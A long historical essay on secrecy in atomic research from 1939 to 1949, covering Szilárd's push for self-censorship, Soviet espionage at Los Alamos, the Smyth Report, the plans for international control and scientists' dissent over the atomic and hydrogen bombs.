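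The best support for this view comes from Britain, where physicists had made a similar mistake and learned of it because the Americans told them. The Germans had nobody to correct them. Ord observes that a laboratory with a wrong answer has little reason to repeat the measurement, and that a conflicting figure from Fermi would have given the Germans a reason to do so.

But Ord also doubts that publication would have helped Germany, since the *Physical Review* published the accurate Soviet figure in 1940 and the Germans apparently missed it. A paper by Fermi would have been harder to miss. Heavy water was also a workable choice, which is a more serious problem for Weart's claim. By April 1942, before the Americans, German physicists had an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed. They then lost time arranging their uranium in layers, and did not try the much better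 lattice until February 1945. Withholding the result probably left a German error uncorrected and made the programme depend on a vulnerable supply of heavy water, but it is unlikely to have decided whether Germany got a bomb.

### What others inferred from the missing papers

Breit's committee could not hide that papers were missing. TIME reported that American scientific journals had adopted voluntary censorship and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

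Accounts differ on when Soviet physicists concluded that America was working on a bomb. Ord, relying on the historian Richard Rhodes, dates this to 1940, when well-known names began to disappear from the journals. But according to Scientific Russia, Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin in 1942. The Nuclear Museum's timeline gives the same year and also lists a letter to Igor Kurchatov, who later headed the Soviet bomb programme.

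The evidence for 1942 is better, because there is a known letter and the army recalled Flyorov from the front the next year. Soviet behaviour in 1940 does not suggest alarm about America. By Ord's account, the first Soviet atomic spying that year was directed at Germany, which seemed the most likely country to build a bomb. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* used recent research papers, most of them foreign, to argue for military work on uranium. Flyorov and a colleague discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and no American responded to their published report. The two dates may therefore describe different stages, since the American silence could already be noticed in 1940 but the known warning came in 1942.

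Wellerstein explained to Grace that in 1940 the United States government was only paying for experiments to find out whether bombs or reactors were feasible, and that the bomb-building programme did not start until late 1942. Anyone who had concluded in 1940 that the country was building a bomb would therefore have been wrong. The physicists had begun keeping their research secret well before the programme started.

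Much less is known about what the Germans inferred. Wellerstein (2013) found almost nothing published on the question in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* and warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb does not prove the Germans were ignorant of the American project. Ord believes that signs of American work sped up the German programme slightly.

### Bohr's case for openness

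The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the 1939 pact while doubting that it would work. He expected that separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb would take the efforts of an entire country, and that military experts would find out any result that mattered. He also objected on principle because, according to Ord, he believed that science had to be completely open and stand above national disputes for the world to make progress.

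Szilárd was more worried about the consequences of being wrong. Silence for a time would do limited harm if no bomb was possible, but an article could help Hitler get one if it was. He wanted physicists to keep sharing results with trusted colleagues. He also thought that if Columbia stopped publishing, Joliot-Curie would eventually have to stop too, because until he did, the Americans would see French results while the French would not see American ones.

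The graphite episode gives some support to both men's views. Defenders of openness held that science needs public criticism to correct its errors, and Bothe's error went uncorrected for lack of it. That would have been a loss to everyone in peacetime, but it was what Szilárd wanted in a war against Germany. The cyclotron inventor Ernest Lawrence wrote to Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed any such censorship six months earlier, but that America was now "essentially on a war basis".

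Nobody on either side, including the people who built the system, seems to have expected the secrecy to last. Wellerstein told Grace that the 1939 campaign had only modest success, but that the review of papers it introduced was Szilárd's most important legacy. Physicists first censored themselves, then journals took over, then civilian officials, and by 1943 the army was in charge.

In 1944 Bohr extended his case for openness to the bomb, proposing to bring the Soviet Union in as a partner before anyone used the weapon. He hoped to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was receptive, but Churchill rejected the proposal outright. Ord argues that the plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies already had much of the information, but he does not claim that it would have prevented the Cold War.

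### How far Germany got and what the Allies believed

Germany had started first. By October 1939, many German universities were working for the army's project, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. But when the physicists' experimental reactor first showed a gain in neutrons in 1942, they did not press for a large programme. German planners expected a bomb to require an immense effort, more than they could spare, and thought it very unlikely that any other country would succeed. They had given up on building a bomb by the end of the year, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, though research continued on a small scale. The physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

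A shortage of money does not fully explain this, because Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on its wartime bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. Ord puts more weight on the loss of scientists. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work had been cited before 1933 emigrated.

These weaknesses affect how much credit Szilárd deserves. Katja Grace examined his efforts in a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusion that his secrecy probably reduced the progress one could have expected from the German project at the time, but may have made little difference in the end, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. That seems fair, since he could not have known in 1940 that the Germans would hold themselves back.

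In early 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a pound or two of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. They secretly told the British government, and argued that Britain needed its own bomb as a counter-threat because no shelter could protect people from a German one. British findings later persuaded American officials that a bomb was practical.

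American fear of Germany peaked in mid-1942, just as German interest was falling. In June Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. He had no intelligence to support this, but assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans and had started earlier. They knew much the same physics, but had reached a different judgement about whether a bomb was worth attempting. In the simple race models, an unknown rival's strength is a matter of chance. Compton instead assumed the worst, which also helped his case for more resources.

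The Allies learned only gradually that there was no German bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Its agents could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely but did not consider the question settled. By June the secretary of war was telling members of Congress that America *had* been in a serious race. In November Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of a mission that followed Allied troops to search German laboratories, concluded that there was no German bomb. Groves was not fully satisfied until the spring of 1945.

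Preston (2017) writes that the Allies did not know until shortly before Germany's surrender that there was no threat of a German bomb. They were not certain until then, but the British had believed it, with good reason, for more than a year. Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies spied so little on the German programme when they were willing to go to such lengths to sabotage the Norwegian plant.

Work on the bomb continued partly because intelligence could not rule out a hidden German project, and the consequences of missing one seemed unbearable. The American project had also acquired a second target, Japan. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, told Roosevelt that the project's emphasis would change if the bomb was meant for Japan, which had no bomb to deter. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear that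 Germany was not a competitor. Szilárd stayed on the project and in July 1945 petitioned against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a real chance to surrender.

Ord thinks the decision to race was reasonable, given what the Allies knew. The decision is easy to defend for 1942, but by 1944 fear of Germany was a much weaker reason to continue. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

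## The American nuclear monopoly and how it ended, 1942–1949

The physicists who stopped publishing in 1940 wanted to keep the atomic bomb from Germany. After the army took over the American work in 1942, its security officers also tried to keep it from Japan and the Soviet Union, an ally. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history from the US Department of Energy, reports that no German or Japanese spy got into the project, but that Soviet agents got into Los Alamos and several other sites. The American monopoly ended after four years, on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb of almost the same design as the first American bomb, tested in July 1945.

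### What passed through wartime security

About half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project at some point, according to Ord. General Groves relied on compartmentalisation, so people learned only what they needed for their jobs. The FBI and the project's counterintelligence officers also looked for spies and caught some. In February 1943 they discovered Soviet approaches to physicists at Berkeley, put the physicists under surveillance and, where possible, had them drafted into the army and posted away from secret work. A year later the project dismissed several employees of its Chicago laboratory whom the FBI suspected of passing on information.

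Four men who escaped detection during the war gave the Soviet Union far more. Three of them worked at Los Alamos on or near the plutonium bomb, or implosion bomb. It has shaped explosive charges called lenses and, at its centre, an initiator that releases the first neutrons.

| Spy | Position | What he passed on | How his atomic spying came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | Summary of the MAUD report, Britain's study of whether a bomb was practical (September 1941) | Soviet files released in the 1990s |
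| Klaus Fuchs | German physicist in the British programme, at Los Alamos 1944–46 | British research from late 1941; very detailed documents on the implosion bomb (October 1945) | Confessed in January 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | American physicist at Los Alamos | Description of the implosion bomb and of how to purify plutonium (late 1944) | Intercepted Soviet messages released in the 1990s |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the lenses and the initiator (September 1945) | Confessed in 1950 |

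Cairncross maintained until his death in 1995 that his information was "relatively innocuous". The Soviet files contradict him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. His summary of the MAUD report reached Moscow at about the time American scientists saw the report itself, and perhaps slightly earlier. The head of the American uranium committee had delayed their access by filing his copy without showing it to them.

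The list of spies is still incomplete. Historians confirmed a fourth wartime spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, as Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) recounts. Nobody has identified "Perseus", a physicist who handed over 237 summaries of secret American research papers in spring 1943. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, noted that the latest documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages. A separate Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 typed pages.

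Most of the spies were volunteers who acted out of conviction. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing of each other's spying, so Soviet intelligence could check Fuchs's material against Hall's. Compartmentalisation was little protection against a physicist whose job was to design the bomb. The Soviet Union was also an ally, and the United States was openly sending it huge quantities of goods and industrial information under the Lend-Lease programme. Soviet officers called the stolen documents "Super Lend-Lease" and flew them out from the airfield used for Lend-Lease shipments. OSTI concludes that, with so many communist sympathisers in the country, security officers probably could not have kept the spies out.

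### How much time the spying saved

Ord gives the common estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, while OSTI puts the gain at at least 12 to 18 months. The historian Richard Rhodes bases his estimate of two years mainly on plutonium. Soviet intelligence learned in March 1943 that a reactor could turn uranium into plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. Without spies, Soviet physicists would have had to wait until the Americans published this in August 1945.

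Soviet physicists also learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium. Until then they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator, and had calculated correctly that it would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. The news that the Americans and British were planning to use natural uranium was enough to make them try other arrangements, and they almost immediately thought of the lattice, in which lumps of uranium sit at intervals inside the moderator.

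The plutonium secret alone could have saved the Soviet programme at most 29 months, the time between March 1943 and August 1945. The programme could not have made full use of that time, because in 1943 it had about 20 scientists and a couple of tonnes of uranium, while a graphite reactor needs about 50 tonnes. This supports the lower estimates of the time saved. The later material on implosion saved time in a different way, by giving Soviet scientists a bomb design they knew would work.

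A speaker on the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* says that the Soviets would have built a bomb anyway, but that spying helped them avoid the Americans' failed approaches and finish at a fraction of the cost. The claim about cost is doubtful, because *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites one historian's estimate that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one in absolute terms.

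The usual estimate is that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. If that is right, without spying the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in 1950 or 1951, and the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years.

### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

Soviet leaders knew by early 1942 that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb, but they enlarged their own programme only slightly. Ord compares their position to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. Spies could report that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, but could not prove that one was feasible. The explosion over Hiroshima proved it, and did far more than any stolen document to increase how much Stalin was willing to spend. The Soviet Union expanded its programme at once.

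Six days after Hiroshima, the American government published an official history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves had commissioned it, partly to justify the money he had spent. He also expected his scientists to talk once they returned to their universities. With an official account in print, they would know what they could discuss, and the government could prosecute anyone who went further. The Smyth Report covered the separation of uranium isotopes, the building of reactors and the production of plutonium. It left out implosion and several other technical details.

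People still disagree about how much the Smyth Report helped the Soviet bomb project. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, states that the report did not contain enough to aid a rival. Zaidi and Dafoe call it especially helpful to the Soviet project, and report that the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed in 30,000 copies. Ord thinks it mainly confirmed what Soviet spies had already reported. These judgements are easier to reconcile given that few people in Moscow could see the stolen papers, while a printed book could go to every engineer on the project. A rival without spies would have gained much more from it. The historian Michael Gordin adds that readers could infer from the report's omissions which methods had probably not worked.

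The first edition included a sentence about the "poisoning" of the reactors at Hanford, the American plutonium works, where a fission product absorbed so many neutrons that it stifled the chain reaction. The problem had surprised the Americans, and Groves wanted to keep it secret, so he had the sentence removed from the second edition. Within months, Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, noticed the deletion and realised that the problem was important. If Groves had left the sentence in, they might have overlooked it, as Soviet physicists had overlooked the published paper on neptunium.

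### The attempt to corner uranium

Groves also tried to keep the bomb from others by buying up uranium. Wellerstein, quoted by Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, explains that no amount of knowledge will make an atomic bomb without it. The richest known source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose ore was typically 65 per cent uranium. During the war the Americans kept the mine secret and had it taken off maps. By the end of the war a joint American and British trust controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output.

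A shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet programme. The American plutonium programme had used about 500 tonnes of natural uranium, and Soviet scientists had far less. But Soviet troops found German stocks in 1945, and Kurchatov later said that these allowed him to start his first plutonium reactor about a year earlier.

The plan's more basic weakness was that uranium is common in low-grade ore. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to exploit such ore quickly. Yet President Truman acknowledged in his October 1945 statement of policy that poorer ores were widely distributed. By the 1950s it was clear that there was far more uranium than experts had believed, and controlling the mines was no longer feasible. Cornering the rich ore could therefore delay a rival's first bombs and make them more expensive, but it could not prevent them.

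In February 1945 Soviet intelligence learned, probably from the British diplomat Donald Maclean, that the Western allies were trying to buy up the world's uranium supply. This gave Moscow good evidence that its wartime partners were acting against it.

### Forecasts that nobody could challenge

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, gave various estimates, but from November 1945 he usually said twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about five years after Bush and Conant gave their advice and four years after Hiroshima.

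Groves was confident partly because of the ore and partly because he thought Soviet industry was too crude for precision work. As late as 1948 he described the comparison with America as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Others noted that the Soviet economy was in ruins and burdened with the occupation of Eastern Europe. But Zaidi and Dafoe report a calculation by Carl Shulman that Soviet output in 1946 was roughly 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. A dictator could impose that cost on even a very poor country if it was spread over several years.

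American officials had little information to help them correct the forecast. During the war neither the American nor the British secret service had an agent in Moscow. The Soviet laboratory was in the city and was not well hidden. When the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his first visit and asked some children for directions, one told him it was over the fence, "where they're making the atomic bomb".

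Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy helped Groves's mistaken forecast of a long monopoly to prevail. Because he treated the uranium trust as a state secret, outsiders could not examine one of his main reasons for the forecast. The project's rules on who could discuss what constrained Bush, Conant and Szilárd, who thought that the Soviet Union could find enough good ore. The public trusted Groves because he presumably knew the most secrets. He also persuaded Truman, who by early 1946 expected the monopoly to last a long time, although he had said publicly in October 1945 that no country could keep one for long. In October 1947, however, about 60 per cent of Americans mistakenly believed that the Soviet Union was already producing atomic bombs in quantity.

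The number of American bombs was guarded even more closely. It was so small that there was good reason to hide it from Moscow, but Groves and the few others who knew it also hid it from the officers who had to plan a war. In January 1946 a planning committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up attacks on 17 Soviet cities, assuming the air force would have 196 bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. None of the bases in the plan had the pits needed to load the bombs into aircraft. Truman himself did not know the number in 1946 and was visibly shocked when he heard it in 1947.

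Secrecy also delayed serious thought about what to do with the weapon. Few officials could consider international control before August 1945, because few knew about the bomb. At a crucial cabinet meeting that September, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, proposed an agreement with the Soviet Union, and some of his colleagues thought he wanted to hand over the bomb. Secrecy contributed to this confusion, but so did Stimson's poor explanation of his proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe concede that secrecy can sometimes help governments cooperate, by letting them make offers that a hostile public would punish.

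### Three plans for international control

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share basic atomic science with every country, but said they would withhold practical information until there were safeguards against its use in weapons. The next month the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist. Oppenheimer wrote most of their report, which appeared in March 1946.

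The Acheson-Lilienthal plan rested on the view that inspection alone would not work. It proposed the following arrangement:

1. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and refineries.
2. It would also run every activity that could lead directly to a bomb, and would do its own research on weapons so that it could recognise a threat.
3. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a great advantage by seizing those on its soil if the system collapsed.
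4. Countries could run power reactors under licence, using fuel that the authority had "denatured", meaning made unsuitable for bombs.
5. The United States would hand over its information, plants and bombs in stages, but would continue making bombs until the authority existed.

Under such a system, a secret national mine would be a violation, so inspectors would not need to work out what a government intended to do with its uranium. Oppenheimer wanted control to depend on something other than secrecy, and the report said that once the plan was in full operation there would "no longer be secrets about atomic energy". But it left open whether the authority would destroy the American bombs or keep them. The plan also relied on denaturing, an unproven technique that other scientists soon criticised as impractical and that nobody has made work.

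Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. The plan he took to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 left mining and refining to private industry under inspection. It would begin with a survey of uranium resources, which would require the Soviet Union to reveal its own. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no great power could veto it in the Security Council. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the system was working.

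Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it alone would have had to disarm. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

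In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The talks continued without result until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its bomb.

### Why the plans failed

One explanation is that Baruch was to blame. According to Summerscales, Soviet officials had been cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but turned hostile when Baruch added sanctions they could not veto. American critics at the time, including Acheson, thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, by war if necessary, whatever the rules of the Security Council. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected more to the order of the stages. He argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining chips were its uranium resources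 and the state of its research, both unknown to the Americans, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

Others blame Stalin. After August 1945 he was fully committed to getting a bomb, and he opposed any foreign inspection on Soviet soil. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The case against Stalin is stronger than the case against Baruch, because the original plan was in one respect even more intrusive than Baruch's. It would have let an international body own Soviet mines, which a ruler who refused foreign inspectors was unlikely to accept. Cautious interest in March 1946 is weak evidence that he would have signed. But the evidence on Soviet thinking is limited, since historians have had far better access to American records.

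The American government was not strongly committed to an agreement either. It had discharged nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946, and the bomb looked like a cheap substitute for an army in Europe. In February, news of Soviet spying had reduced public support for sharing anything, and by the middle of the year Truman's administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Oppenheimer considered Soviet refusal an essential reason for the failure, but he also called the American plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He thought Washington should have approached the Soviet leaders directly instead of working through the United Nations.

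Better diplomacy would still have had to solve two problems. First, any transfer has to happen in stages, and whoever moves first is exposed if the other side then stops. Second, the Americans needed to see enough of the Soviet Union to rule out a hidden bomb programme, but Stalin regarded access on that scale as a danger in itself. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for failure, and that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or much less conflict over Europe, might have changed the result.

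### How the 1946 Act cut off Britain

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act only six weeks after Baruch had presented his plan, while the delegates were still arguing in New York. The Act followed a long campaign by scientists against military control of atomic energy. It created "restricted data", which mainly covered atomic weapons and the materials for them, and set punishments for passing such data on to help a foreign country. It also banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Wu suggests that these clauses may have made foreigners doubt American promises to give up the monopoly.

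Britain had the most to lose. It had started the first concerted bomb programme and given the Americans its research in 1941, then paused its own work and sent its experts to join the Manhattan Project as a junior partner. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed during the war to cooperate on atomic development, but they kept the agreement so secret that Truman did not know of it, and he ignored it when he found out. The Act then made sharing atomic information illegal, with no exception for wartime partners. The condition for lifting the ban depended on negotiations in which the Soviet Union could block any agreement, so Stalin's refusal helped to keep American information from Britain.

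The British had already restarted their bomb project after Hiroshima, but the Act forced them to repeat work in which their own scientists had taken part. It could not stop those who had been at Los Alamos from using what they had learned there. One of them, Fuchs, joined the British programme in 1946 and kept passing secrets to the Soviet Union until he was exposed. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, from which the Americans had most wanted to keep their work secret.

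Ord gives dates for three technologies in the first five nuclear powers. The figures in brackets are the number of years each country lagged behind the United States. A fusion bomb, or hydrogen bomb, gets much of its energy from joining light atoms and can be far more powerful than a fission bomb.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 (4) | 1952 (7) | 1960 (15) | 1964 (19) |
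| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 (1) | 1957 (5) | 1968 (16) | 1967 (15) |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 (1) | 1968 (9) | 1985 (26) | 1971 (12) |

Some of the entries are debatable. Britain bought its Polaris missiles from the United States. The Soviet device of 1953 used fusion but got most of its power from fission, and the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb came in 1955, which would make the lag three years. On either date, the American monopoly on the hydrogen bomb was shorter than the one on the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union already had a nuclear industry, and the United States had started its hydrogen bomb programme in response to the Soviet test of 1949.

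## Scientists' dissent over the atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1945–1954

Scientists who objected to American policy on the bomb had their main political success with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They helped to stop the army from running atomic energy in peacetime, but the law was less open than they had wanted and cut Britain off from American research. Other scientists resigned, wrote secret reports, petitioned the president or gave unwelcome advice through official channels. These efforts changed little, although some dissenters foresaw the arms race better than General Groves did.

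### Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project for fear that Germany would get a bomb first, and left Los Alamos in December 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned towards the end of the year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily refuted the accusation, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland.

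His departure was therefore unlikely to persuade anyone else. From earlier and later conversations, he gathered that some colleagues who shared his doubts stayed to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most scientists, he thought, had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work. The physicist Richard Feynman said in an interview, recounted in CERN Courier, that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

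Rotblat's account of why he left the project may be too simple. When he first published it in 1985, he warned that he had left out personal matters of some importance. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's view that the British pushed Rotblat out. Groves worried that foreigners would take the project's secrets home after the war. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos, could avoid trouble with Groves by removing those who were not British, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. This does not rule out a moral motive, but it makes Rotblat a weaker example of someone who left on principle alone.

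### The Franck Report

Organised dissent began at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where the scientists had finished most of their main tasks and had time to think about what would follow. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. A group under the physicist James Franck began writing a reply soon after hearing of this, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

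Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, considered three ways in which the United States might stay safe without an international agreement, and rejected each of them:

- **Secrecy.** Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years.
- **Control of uranium.** A country covering a fifth of the world's land was very unlikely to have no large deposits of its own.
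- **Industrial strength.** The United States could build more and better bombs than anyone else, but they would not stop a surprise attack. A rival afraid of being outnumbered might even be tempted to strike first.

The remaining option was an international agreement, which would require trust. Franck and colleagues thought other countries would not trust a nation that had secretly prepared an atomic bomb and suddenly used it on a city, so they proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

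The Franck Report also argued that if an international agreement was out of reach, the United States might do better not to reveal the bomb at all, even by a demonstration. Other countries would then enter the race reluctantly, without knowing that "the thing does work", and the American lead would grow. The report acknowledged that Congress might not pay for a weapon it had never seen, that leaks could start the race anyway, and that a secret programme would itself arouse distrust.

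The Franck Report was about right in predicting that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. But Franck and his colleagues did not know how much Soviet spies had already passed on, so they overestimated what the United States could still hide from Moscow by staying silent. Their argument about feasibility still partly holds, because Stalin greatly expanded his programme only after Hiroshima.

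The Interim Committee's four scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, rejected the proposal. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's blog, quotes their reply that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They were answering a question about how to defeat Japan, while Franck's group was mainly concerned with what would happen after the war. Military censors later inked out a sentence in every copy of the Franck group's report and elsewhere changed "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand times".

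### The petition and the poll

Szilárd, who had helped write the Franck Report, drafted a petition to President Truman in July. His first draft, reproduced in *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it. He then softened the request to win wider support. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and still refused to surrender.

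The army controlled who could sign the petition and how it travelled. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), many workers did not know they were making a bomb and so could not object to it. At Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, the military stopped people from circulating the petition because the text implied a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to collect signatures, telling him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels and did not send it to the secretary of war's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither the secretary nor Truman saw it.

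Compton also had the Chicago scientists polled. The laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, gave these results in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945):

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the way most effective for a prompt surrender | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
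| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both opponents and supporters of the bombing could cite the poll, because 85 per cent of the voters wanted something milder than immediate full use, but 87 per cent chose options that allowed full use in the end. The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest, since it could mean a harmless explosion or the destruction of a naval base. The poll does show that others besides the 70 people who signed Szilárd's petition wanted to give Japan a warning.

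### The campaign over the 1946 Act

After Hiroshima, the scientists could argue in public. In October 1945 the Truman administration backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians and set prison terms of up to ten years for breaking its secrecy rules. Groves, Bush and Conant testified for it. *The Manhattan Project* reports that Lawrence, Fermi and, with some misgivings, Oppenheimer found it acceptable, while many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge did not.

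The opponents wanted civilian control, argued that the secrecy rules would damage science, and wanted the United States to seek international control of atomic weapons. According to *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021), staff at the separate laboratories telephoned and telegraphed each other, and by the end of October the project's four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington, who would meet senators three times a week. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown, and that a House committee flooded with protests had begun to overhaul the bill.

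The scientists also found allies outside the laboratories, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. By the end of November, Truman had withdrawn his support for the May-Johnson bill. On 20 December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that denied the military control of atomic energy and encouraged the spread of scientific information.

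The scientists won on the first of these points when Congress, despite objections from Groves, placed atomic energy, including the weapons, under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. They lost on the second. Congresswoman Helen Gahagan Douglas argued that America's advantage in weapons could only be temporary, while open research could preserve its lead in science, but in February 1946 news of Soviet spying turned opinion against her. *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* records that the section on spreading information became one headed "Control of Information". Congress also added a committee through which the military could advise the commission. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for civilian control, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

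The Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the campaign, calls itself instrumental in the Act's passage in *Our History*. That is its own assessment, and many members of Congress shared the American tradition of civilian government that the scientists were defending. But the May-Johnson bill had the support of the White House, the army and the best-known scientists, and it would probably have passed without organised opposition.

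### Eight advisers against the hydrogen bomb

The 1946 Act also gave scientists a formal place in government by creating a nine-member General Advisory Committee to advise the commission on technical questions. The committee's most important test came after Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had set off its first atomic explosion. According to The New York Review of Books, Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, called for a "quantum jump" in a memorandum to his colleagues on 5 October. He meant an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the Super.

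Eight of the nine advisers met at the end of the month, with Oppenheimer as chairman, and none endorsed such an effort. They did not oppose nuclear weapons as such. In the same report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted the commission to study ways of producing more fissile material, step up work on battlefield atomic weapons, and develop "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion to strengthen a fission explosion.

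The Super was meant to use the heat of a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The advisers thought it would almost certainly need tritium, a rarer form that ignites more easily, as an intermediate step. They thought an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of success within five years. Only building and exploding a design could show whether it worked, so the United States could not investigate the weapon thoroughly without also developing it. A successful test would also reveal that the weapon was feasible.

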